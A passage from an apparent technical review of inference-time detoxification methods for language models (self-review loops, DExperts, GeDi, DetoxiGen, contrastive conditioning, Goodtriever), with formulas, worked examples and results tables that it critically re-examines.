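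The model checks only sentences that contain a listed word, so improving its judgement cannot help the loop catch toxic sentences without one. The share of toxic sentences that the loop catches is the share that contain a listed word multiplied by the share of those that the model recognises as toxic. If these shares are 30% and 95%, the loop catches 28.5% of toxic sentences, and perfect judgement would raise this only to 30%.

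AutoMod, the filter on the streaming platform Twitch, shows the problem on a larger scale. It uses machine learning but relies heavily on slurs. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to test channels that only they could see. AutoMod blocked 7% of the hateful ToxiGen statements and 6% of the hateful tweets from ImplicitHate. When the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it blocked all of them.

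At its strictest setting, AutoMod also blocked 98.5% of a set of inoffensive sentences that used sensitive words, for example in an educational context. A second stage like SRD's would probably let most of these through, but it would not catch the hateful statements that never triggered the filter. SRD's lists should do better than AutoMod on ToxiGen, since they come from ToxiGen prompts and contain ordinary words such as "lazy".

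### A model as judge of its own text

In SRD, one model writes the text, supplies the list and judges the result. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage because SRD needs no human labels or outside classifier. But the model is likely to make the same errors in all three steps. If it doesn't classify a stereotype as toxic, it may write it, leave its typical words off the list, and approve it if some other word triggers a check. The accuracy test above doesn't measure this because the models judged ToxiGen statements written by GPT-3, not their own text.

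Evidence from other tasks shows that models can be poor critics of their own output. *Self-Correction Bench*, for instance, includes errors in mathematical reasoning.

 

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own text, although they correct the same error when it comes from a user. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind-spot rate averages 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. The models could evidently find the errors once something triggered a check. SRD triggers a check and presents the text in a new prompt, much as if someone else had written it, so this weakness may matter little for SRD.

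A model's leniency towards its own output is harder to rule out. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, analysed 7,489 verdicts by individual models. Judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, even after adjusting for differences in judges' strictness and responders' quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right. More capable models were more inclined to prefer their own wrong answer, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. SRD's one-word verdict excludes such reasoning. Allowing it would add computation to every check, and using a second model as judge would give up the self-sufficiency that Zhang and colleagues value.

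### How clean the rewrites are

When the loop does find a toxic sentence, the rewrite almost never scores above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on 3,000, 6,000 and 20,000 ToxiGen prompts with each of the four models and a list of 50 words. In ten of the twelve runs, no rewrite scored above 0.5. The exceptions were the largest runs of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had toxic ratios of 0.01% and 0.02%, or one or two rewrites each.

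They also report that scores fell further for more toxic originals, with a regression coefficient of 0.96. This adds little, because the drop is bound to track the original score when nearly all the rewrites score low.

These figures cover only the rewrites, so they exclude toxic sentences that stay in the text because they contain no listed word. Zhang and colleagues give no toxic ratio for the loop's complete output, so SRD's effect as an inference-time method remains unknown.

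The same limitation affects their comparison with self-correction, a technique from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. There, the prompt asks the model to avoid bias and to reason about how to do so before it answers. Zhang and colleagues adapted this to toxicity and ran it on the same 3,000 prompts as SRD:

| Model | Toxic ratio, self-correction | Toxic ratio, SRD rewrites | Mean of 50 highest scores, self-correction | Mean of 50 highest scores, SRD rewrites |
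|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.301 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.25% | 0.00% | 0.467 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.293 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.369 | 0.180 |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues give the mean of the 50 highest SRD scores as 0.191 here but as 0.109 in their main results on the rewrites. The 0.191 may be a copying error, since it is identical to the figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Self-correction's 0.467 is far higher than either value.

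SRD has the lower scores throughout, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning alone is not enough for detoxification, but the evidence for this is thin. A toxic ratio of 0.07% means about two toxic replies in 3,000. Self-correction also appears to produce a full reply to every prompt, whereas the SRD columns contain only passages that the loop caught and rewrote. For someone who wants clean output without fine-tuning, self-correction may even have performed better, because its toxic ratio seems to cover everything the user would read.

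This is a little surprising, since SRD's models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability to self-correct emerged only at 22 billion. But they tested for stereotypes and discrimination, not toxicity. In their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the technique reduced a measure of stereotype bias by 84%. A later paper, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024), disputes the size threshold, while *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models lack moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback when they correct themselves.

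### What the rewrites do to the meaning

The rewrite about the lazy students is polite, but it replaces blame with a recommendation to support them. That change may be welcome in a school report, but it would falsify an account of what an angry parent said. The formula can also fail to remove an insult. A sentence saying that an ethnic group "may benefit from additional motivation" would probably get a low toxicity score and still be insulting.

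Zhang and colleagues compared SRD's pairs with those of ParaDetox, whose rewrites come from human contributors. They measured similarity of meaning by comparing embeddings of each original and its rewrite. They also measured the share of rewrites that a classifier rated non-toxic, and assessed fluency with a model that rates whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. They combined the three measures into a J-score, which they define as the cube root of the product. The last two columns below are recalculated from the three components.

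| Pairs | Similarity | Non-toxic share | Fluency | Published J-score | Product | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, from ToxiGen | 0.785 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.918 |
| ParaDetox | 0.933 | 0.969 | 0.771 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.887 |
| SRD, from ParaDetox | 0.794 | 0.909 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.556 | 0.822 |

Zhang and colleagues say SRD's lower similarity is deliberate. The model rewrites whole sentences, while ParaDetox's contributors changed as little as possible. Low similarity is also not always a fault, because if the point of a sentence is that some group is inferior, a rewrite that keeps the meaning is still hateful.

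About 9% of SRD's rewrites of ParaDetox sentences still counted as toxic, compared with 3% of the human rewrites. SRD's near-zero toxic ratios on ToxiGen therefore don't carry over to all other kinds of toxic text.

The published J-scores contain an error. The first two equal the plain product of their components, not the cube root of that product, and the third, 0.769, matches neither. Even a perfect fluency score of 1 would give a plain product of only 0.72 in the third row. The fluency value in that row is also identical to ParaDetox's, which suggests another copying error.

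This matters because only the third row compares SRD with human rewriters on sentences from the same source. SRD's published score is higher than the human rewriters' score, 0.769 against 0.697, but its recalculated score is lower than theirs under either formula.

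## Steering token scores with toxic and non-toxic models

Some sentences become toxic through ordinary words that no list could sensibly contain. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" as the next word suggests an assault. Their method, DExperts, detects such cases with two extra language models, an expert further trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert further trained on toxic ones. When the anti-expert gives a token a higher score than the expert does, DExperts lowers that token's score in the base model, which generates the text.

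### The DExperts rule

All three models read the text so far and compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Write $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's. The software draws the next token from

$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\alpha = 0$ the base model writes as usual.

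The same rule has a second form in probabilities. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so $z_i = \log P_i + c$, and likewise for the other two models. The constants drop out when the softmax rescales everything to add up to 1. That leaves

$$\tilde{P}_i \propto P_i \left(\frac{P_i^+}{P_i^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Each token keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much likelier the expert finds it than the anti-expert does.

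Take the earlier example, "The neighbours said he was", with base logits of 2, 1 and 0. The expert and anti-expert logits here are invented, and $\alpha$ is 2:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| stupid | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 + 2 × (−1.5) = −2 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
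| late | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The second form gives the same result. The expert's probability for "stupid" is 0.10 and the anti-expert's is 0.45, a ratio of 0.22. Squaring the ratio gives 0.049, so "stupid" keeps about a twentieth of its weight, while the weights of the other two tokens are multiplied by 2.7 before rescaling.

Unlike vocabulary shifting, DExperts computes a new correction at every step. In a sentence about weedkiller, the toxic and non-toxic models should both give "kill" a similarly high probability, so the ratio of the two probabilities is near 1 and the word's original probability barely changes.

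### Why the base model chooses the candidates

The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, and it is mostly noise because language models estimate such small probabilities badly. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.00001 to a token that makes no sense at this point in the text. If the expert gives it 0.0001 and the anti-expert 0.000001, the ratio is 100. With $\alpha = 2$, the token's weight rises 10,000-fold to 0.1, and the software may well pick it.

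Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model, with a total probability of 0.9, before they add the correction. In the example, this removes "late", and the correction then gives "quiet" a probability of 0.993 and "stupid" 0.007. The correction can't restore nonsense tokens that nucleus sampling has removed, however high the expert scores them.

The drawback is that DExperts can only choose among words that are already likely under the base model. If a prompt breaks off just before an obvious swearword and the nucleus contains only swearwords, DExperts will pick one of them.

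### GeDi and Bayes' rule

GeDi (Generative Discriminators), which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a similar contrast but turns it into a classifier. Its guiding model can predict the next token under either of two labels, toxic and non-toxic. Bayes' rule then converts the two predictions into the probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with token $i$. In a simplified form, with both labels equally likely beforehand, that probability is

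$$c_i = \frac{P_i^+}{P_i^+ + P_i^-}$$

and the new token probabilities are proportional to $P_i\,c_i^{\,\omega}$, where $\omega$ sets the strength.

If $r$ is the ratio $P_i^+/P_i^-$ from the DExperts rule, then $c_i = r/(1+r)$. For a strongly toxic token, $r$ is small and the two factors are almost equal. For a very clean token, $r$ can grow without limit, but $c_i$ can't exceed 1. So GeDi mainly penalises suspicious tokens, while DExperts also promotes clean ones. With the numbers above, $c_i$ is 0.18 for "stupid" and 0.62 for the other two tokens. At $\omega = 2$, GeDi would give "stupid" a probability of 0.027, more than four times its probability under DExperts.

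GeDi normally runs at a much higher strength. Liu and colleagues used the recommended value of 30, which gives a token with $c = 0.5$ only 0.4% of the weight of an equally likely token with $c = 0.6$. At that strength, small differences in $c$ easily outweigh the base model's probabilities, which may be one reason GeDi's output scores poorly for fluency.

### The 2021 results

Liu and colleagues took their training data from online comments that human annotators had rated for a Jigsaw competition. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, which were not paired with each other.

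The base model, GPT-2 Large, generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with $\alpha = 2$. The table also includes results for the non-toxic expert used alone and for DAPT, the further training on clean web documents that Gehman and colleagues tested in 2020. The diversity column shows the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

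| Method | EMT | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
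| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters, and with large experts its perplexity was only slightly higher than DAPT's. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly works better than using them to estimate a class, as GeDi does. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because they ran GeDi with the guiding model its developers had released, which differed from their own experts in other ways besides the formula used.

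PPLM had been the best method in the 2020 test, but it barely reduced toxicity here. The more lenient sampling in the 2020 test probably made PPLM look much better, but that may not explain the whole difference, because Liu and colleagues also retrained PPLM's classifier for the larger model.

DExperts needs only the base model's output, so it can steer a model whose weights are secret, as long as all the models share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tried this on Ada, a version of GPT-3. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but these were enough. With the GPT-2 experts, Ada's toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

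They also asked people to judge the texts. For 120 of the prompts, they paired continuations from DExperts (using large experts) with continuations from untreated GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, making two pairs per prompt for each comparison. Three crowdworkers compared the texts in each of the 960 pairs for toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt, and could rate them equal. The crowdworkers judged DExperts less toxic more often than each of the four alternatives. They chose DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent.

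That lead seems modest beside a three-quarters cut in toxicity probability because the crowdworkers saw single continuations of harmless prompts rather than the worst of 25. Most single continuations are inoffensive with or without steering.

Weaker steering can leave sexist content that a word filter would miss. In one published example, the prompt describes a woman who took pictures with a man in a photo booth "and watched him". GPT-2 continued with sex in a bathroom. DExperts at $\alpha = 2$ continued with him playing drums on a rooftop patio. At $\alpha = 1$, it continued with him doing chores "like a good girlfriend should", which is a sexist cliché.

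### What the non-toxic expert adds

On its own, the non-toxic expert still produced at least one toxic continuation for 46% of the prompts. It is useful because of what it has in common with the anti-expert.

Both models learned from online comments, so both have picked up the habits of people who write comments, including their slang and favourite topics. Subtracting one from the other removes most of these shared habits and leaves the difference in toxicity. Without the expert, the base model has to take its place, and the rule becomes

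$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^-\right)$$

The shortened rule contrasts general web text with toxic comments, so it penalises anything typical of comments. Suppose the base model gives the token "lol" a probability of 0.01 and both comment models give it 0.05. Under the full rule, the ratio of the two comment models' probabilities is 1, so the token's weight doesn't change. Under the shortened rule with $\alpha = 2$, its weight is multiplied by $(0.01/0.05)^2 = 0.04$, even though the token isn't toxic.

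Dropping the expert raised the toxicity probability from 0.128 to 0.191 and perplexity from 32.4 to 52.0. Diversity fell to 0.73, the lowest in the table. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the poorer contrast. The formula may also contribute, since it triples the base model's own logits. Where the anti-expert has no strong preferences, this works like lowering the temperature to a third.

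A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed a larger gap. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively every time, the full method made 36% of continuations positive, compared with 4% for the version without an expert, which ran at a lower strength. Steering away from negative text evidently isn't the same as steering towards positive text. This difference matters less for toxicity, because almost any neutral continuation is acceptable.

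### A learned prompt as the anti-expert

An anti-expert can be the original model with a learned prefix, called a soft prompt. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built the anti-expert for DetoxiGen by leaving GPT-2 Large unchanged and putting 100 "virtual tokens" in front of the text. These are embeddings that correspond to no word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts them until the model continues the text in the manner of toxic comments. At 1,280 numbers per embedding, the prompt has 128,000 numbers, compared with 774 million in the model.

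DetoxiGen uses no non-toxic examples. It also works on probabilities where DExperts works on logits:

$$P_i' = P_i + \alpha\,(P_i - P_i^{\text{tox}})$$

Here $P_i^{\text{tox}}$ is the probability under the toxic soft prompt. The software clips the results to between 0 and 1, then rescales them. Niu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 5$. At that setting, any token that the soft prompt makes more than 1.2 times as likely gets a probability of zero, so DetoxiGen in effect builds a new blocklist for each token it generates. In the example with the neighbours, "stupid" rises from 0.24 to 0.45, so it would be blocked.

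Niu and colleagues report an EMT of 0.254, a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5 for DetoxiGen, all better than DExperts with large experts. However, their DExperts figures are identical to those from 2021, so they seem to have copied them rather than rerun the method. In their own test on 1,000 prompts, untreated GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.400, compared with 0.520 in the 2021 results, perhaps because Perspective had changed or because the sample was easier. Relative to the matching untreated model, DetoxiGen reduced toxicity probability by 71% and EMT by 49%, while DExperts reduced them by 75% and 40%. Neither method is clearly better at reducing toxicity, but DetoxiGen's advantage in perplexity looks more solid.

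DetoxiGen works without an expert, which is a little surprising given how much worse DExperts' output became without one. The shared weights may explain this. The soft prompt changes little apart from the tone, so most of the model's other tendencies appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel.

Niu and colleagues' tests with mixed model sizes fit this explanation. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with a soft prompt trained on GPT-2 XL, but 0.230 with one that ran on GPT-2 Small. In DExperts, small experts worked at least as well as large ones. The expert and anti-expert in DExperts are the same size, so the peculiarities of a small model cancel whatever the size of the base model. DetoxiGen instead subtracts the toxic model directly from the base model, so the correction includes the effects of any difference in size.

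DetoxiGen also worked on Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, although less well on the largest:

| Model | Toxicity probability, untreated | Toxicity probability, DetoxiGen | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, DetoxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.285 | 0.104 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.275 | 0.112 | 21.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.276 | 0.157 | 22.4 | 26.6 |

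Most of the reduction in toxicity came at low values of $\alpha$. On GPT-2 Large, $\alpha = 1$ lowered the toxicity probability to 0.172, while raising $\alpha$ from 5 to 9 lowered it only from 0.115 to 0.108, and perplexity continued to rise.

### Opposed prompts for a single model

An ordinary written prompt can provide the contrast with even less work. Self-debiasing, the method from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, prompts the model with a statement that the text to follow is rude or hateful, then lowers the probability of any token that this prompt makes more likely. The method needs only a description of what to avoid, without training or toxic examples.

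*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) uses examples instead of a description. In its method, contrastive conditioning, GPT-2 predicts each token three times: from the text alone, from the text preceded by kind sentences ("Everyone loves kittens"), and from the text preceded by racist, sexist and vulgar ones. The method then combines the three predictions using Bayes' rule, much as GeDi does.

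The toxic collection was about 900 tokens long, and GPT-2 can process only 1,024 at a time. Wingate and colleagues therefore compressed each collection into a soft prompt, which they trained until the model's predictions resembled those it made when given the full text. A soft prompt of a single token often reduced toxicity more than the original 900 tokens did. The researchers say they don't really understand why, but they guess that such a short prompt can hold only the general tone and that the method needs nothing more. In a separate reading test, compressed prompts also kept the main theme of a passage but lost its details.

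Wingate and colleagues say the method's results at full strength were competitive with PPLM's, which is a weak recommendation given PPLM's results in the DExperts comparison. The effect also shrank as the base model grew, and they expect the method to do less against subtle sexism than against vulgarity.

*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, later applied the DExperts rule with opposed prompts to a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B. The expert was the model instructed to be careful and respectful, and the anti-expert was the same model with an instruction that described an insulting, hostile assistant. Trache also tried the version without an expert. The thesis doesn't say whether he used the chat-tuned Llama, so this may not be a test on a chat model.

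Trache wanted to fit the tone to each user, so his measure differs from the others. He took his prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated several models' answers. For each prompt, he measured the distance between the new answer and the one the user had accepted by averaging the differences in six Perspective scores for qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. At the highest strength, $\alpha = 2.2$, the average distance fell by 12.65% with the expert and by 9.58% without it. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it rose by 8.65% with the expert and by 15.28% without it.

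This is weak evidence about toxicity rates, because an answer cleaner than the accepted one counts as a miss, just like a ruder one. The distances can also be tiny. For the question "why are fat people so lazy?", the untreated model's answer was 0.015 from the accepted one on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering reduced this to 0.003. The thesis is more useful on the role of the expert. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 70.6% for the untreated model, 70.2% with both instructions and 68.5% with only the hostile one. On the question about weight, the version without an expert started to list reasons why fat people might be inactive, and so partly accepted the insult.

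### Soft contrastive decoding

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use the contrast earlier, to clean the texts a model learns from. They ask a model to rewrite toxic texts politely, steer it away from toxic tokens as it writes, and then fine-tune other models on the rewritten texts. The fine-tuned models generate text without any steering.

Their argument against ordinary contrastive decoding is that it interferes with too much. It discards every token below a certain share of the top token's probability and alters the score of every token that remains, which can make a rewrite drift from the original or lose its sense. The soft version works as follows:

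1. The rewriting model and a small model trained on hate speech both predict the next token, and the software computes a number $\delta$ for how far apart their predictions are.
2. It converts $\delta$ into a strength between 0 and 1, $\alpha = \ln(1+\delta)\,/\,(1+\ln(1+\delta))$.
3. From the tokens that the toxic model prefers, it selects those with the largest gap between the two models. Their number is the share $\alpha$ of the vocabulary, but at least 10 tokens and at most half the vocabulary.
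4. It lowers the logits of the selected tokens by $\alpha$ times the size of the toxic model's logit, and leaves all others alone.

When the two models' predictions are similar, steering barely changes the token scores, and no one has to set its strength by hand. Steering only the most divergent tokens can still affect many of them. A $\delta$ of 0.1 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.087, which means up to 8,700 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

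The software produces several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 640 of these rewrites and tested it on ToxiGen prompts. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18, as measured by Detoxify, an open classifier they used instead of Perspective. Their abstract gives the starting point as 0.42, which is actually the score of the best rival methods. The training also reduced the diversity of the model's output from 0.46 to 0.22.

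Steering helped considerably. In a simpler version with one rewrite per text, training on rewrites from the polite request alone left GPT-2 XL at 0.48, and adding soft contrastive decoding brought it to 0.26. The advantage of soft over ordinary contrastive decoding is less certain. For Llama-2-7B, training on rewrites from ordinary contrastive decoding gave 0.15, while the soft versions gave 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the measure used for $\delta$. For Falcon-7B, another open model, the soft versions did better, with 0.13 to 0.19 against 0.20. Shao and colleagues found that steering added almost nothing when the rewriting model had 7 billion parameters, presumably because a model of that size rewrites well enough from the request alone.

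### The 2026 replication and implicit hate

Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment in May 2026 with GPT-2 Small, the published small experts and $\alpha = 1.5$. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of outputs that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity fell from 4.2% to 0.0%. They describe the 0.0% result as a 100% safety rate.

This result may look far better than the original one because the replication drew one continuation per prompt instead of 25. In the original, 11.8% of prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation with experts of the same size. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would correspond to about 0.5% of single continuations. A sample of a few hundred could easily contain no toxic ones, and Surana and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used. They also added a repetition penalty that they don't list for the untreated model. The replication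 confirms that DExperts works on overtly toxic text, but it doesn't show that the method makes GPT-2 perfectly safe.

They then ran DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, where 1.5% of outputs scored as toxic. They call the difference between 0.0% and 1.5% a robustness gap and attribute it to the anti-expert's training data. That data consists mostly of openly abusive comments, with few of the polite stereotypes that ToxiGen focuses on. DExperts' failures included prejudice presented as statistics and compliments containing an insult.

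The explanation is plausible, but the numbers hardly support it, because Surana and colleagues didn't run the untreated model on ToxiGen. These prompts invite hateful continuations, so DExperts may have brought the rate down to 1.5% from something much higher. The team also allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20, which gives each output more chance to become toxic. But Perspective is poor at recognising hate without swearwords, so the true share of hateful outputs may well be above 1.5%.

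Shao and colleagues did include untreated models when they tested DExperts as a rival method on ToxiGen prompts. These are their results for hate related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Model | Toxicity probability, untreated | Toxicity probability, DExperts | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
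| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 10.7 | 28.2 |

The reductions range from 11% to 51%, all well below the 75% that Liu and colleagues measured on ordinary web prompts. These results are better evidence of a weakness against implicit hate than the replication's 1.5%, although the classifier and base models changed as well as the prompts. The GPT-2 XL result probably also understates what DExperts can do. The steering must have been very mild, because perplexity hardly changed, whereas in 2021 it rose by more than a quarter. With Falcon-7B, by contrast, toxicity probability halved and perplexity nearly tripled.

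Surana and colleagues propose training the anti-expert on implicit hate speech, such as the examples in ToxiGen, but they leave the experiment to others. DExperts would allow this training without changing the base model.

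## Steering token scores with retrieved examples

Extending DExperts to a new kind of abuse requires retraining its anti-expert. *GOODTRIEVER* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing the two tuned models with two searchable stores of online comments, one toxic and one non-toxic. Before choosing each token, the method searches both stores for passages that resemble the text so far and checks which tokens came next. It lowers the probability of tokens that mostly follow the toxic passages.

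### From comments to token probabilities

Goodtriever builds on kNN-LM (kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours"), a 2019 method that improves a model's predictions by looking up similar passages in a single store. According to *Style Locality for Controllable Generation with kNN Language Models* (2023), a 2022 project had already used such a model to control politeness, formality and toxicity, and found that a separate store for each style worked better than a mixed one.

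A store has one entry for every token in its comments. The entry's key is the row of numbers, or activations, that the base model computes for the text before that token, and its value is the token itself. For example, one entry from the comment "He is so lazy" pairs the activations for "He is so" with "lazy". Pozzobon and colleagues took their comments from a Jigsaw collection and used the same labelling rule as DExperts. The toxic store held 9.4 million tokens from about 264,000 comments, and the non-toxic store held 41.7 million tokens from 1.16 million comments. Because the keys are the base model's activations, a developer who changes the base model has to rebuild both stores.

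Generating a token takes four steps:

1. The base model processes the text so far, which gives the usual logits and a row of numbers for the current context.
2. The software finds the 1,024 keys in each store that are closest to that row.
3. It turns the distances into probabilities, separately for each store.
4. It combines these with the base model's prediction using the DExperts rule, with the non-toxic store as expert and the toxic store as anti-expert.

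In the third step, the probability of token $w$ is

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\,v_i = w} e^{-d_i/T}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, $v_i$ is that neighbour's value and $T$ is a temperature. Close neighbours count for more, and neighbours with the same value add up.

Take "The neighbours said he was" again, and suppose that each search returns only three neighbours. The contexts and distances here are invented, and $T$ is 100:

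| Store | Stored context | Next token | Distance | $e^{-d/100}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | "Everyone knows he is" | stupid | 100 | 0.368 | 0.63 |
| Toxic | "Tell that woman to keep" | quiet | 200 | 0.135 | 0.23 |
| Toxic | "As usual the idiot is" | late | 250 | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| Non-toxic | "My flatmate is always" | quiet | 100 | 0.368 | 0.57 |
| Non-toxic | "The driver said we were" | late | 150 | 0.223 | 0.35 |
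| Non-toxic | "I admit my plan was" | stupid | 300 | 0.050 | 0.08 |

For "stupid", the ratio of non-toxic to toxic probability is 0.12. Setting $\alpha = 2$ squares this ratio, so the token keeps about 1.5% of its weight. The ratio for "quiet" and "late" is about 2.5, so their weights grow sixfold. The probability of "quiet" rises from 0.67 in the base model to 0.88, "stupid" falls from 0.24 to 0.001, and "late" rises from 0.09 to 0.12.

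The temperature controls how much the nearest neighbour dominates. At $T = 1$, "stupid" would get practically all of the toxic store's probability. At $T = 500$, the three toxic neighbours would have nearly equal probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Pozzobon and colleagues found that a higher temperature let them steer more strongly before perplexity worsened. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that tuning this temperature is crucial for kNN-LM and, unexpectedly, that an approximate search for neighbours gives better predictions than an exact one.

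All three tokens in my example occur in both stores, but in practice 1,024 neighbours can cover at most 1,024 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The formula gives every other token a probability of zero, so the software has to substitute a small value to keep the ratio defined. This may be why the number of neighbours affects perplexity so much. Perplexity was around 2,000 with 1,024 toxic neighbours and only one non-toxic neighbour, and about 30 with 1,024 toxic and 1,024 non-toxic neighbours.

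### Results on GPT-2 and other models

Pozzobon and colleagues used the same prompts and the same number of continuations as the original DExperts test. Perspective had since begun to give the same text lower toxicity scores, so they ran DExperts again and had Perspective rescore the published continuations of the other methods. DExperts with large experts had an EMT of 0.314 in the 2021 results and 0.21 in the new run, so a comparison with the old figure would have made Goodtriever look far better than DExperts.

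| Method | EMT | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 Large | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.1 |
| Goodtriever, toxic store only | 0.23 | 0.04 | 38.5 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.1 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 |

Goodtriever reduces toxicity slightly less than DExperts and has the same perplexity. The true toxicity gap may be a little larger, because the original DExperts code reached an EMT of 0.19. Pozzobon and colleagues used their own, much faster version of DExperts to compare running times fairly. Goodtriever takes 43% less time per continuation than DExperts and needs one language model instead of three.

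As with DExperts, most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the toxic data, while the non-toxic data keeps the text fluent. Retrieving only clean text seems to reduce toxicity only slightly. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) tested RETRO, a model that uses retrieved passages as it generates text. With Wikipedia as its source, RETRO had a toxicity probability of 35%, compared with 37% for a similar GPT model without retrieval. With its usual source, the retrieved passages were more toxic than the text RETRO generated.

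The effect also held in two other families of open models, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT:

| Base model | EMT, untreated | EMT, Goodtriever | Toxicity probability, untreated | Toxicity probability, Goodtriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
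| Pythia 6.9B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

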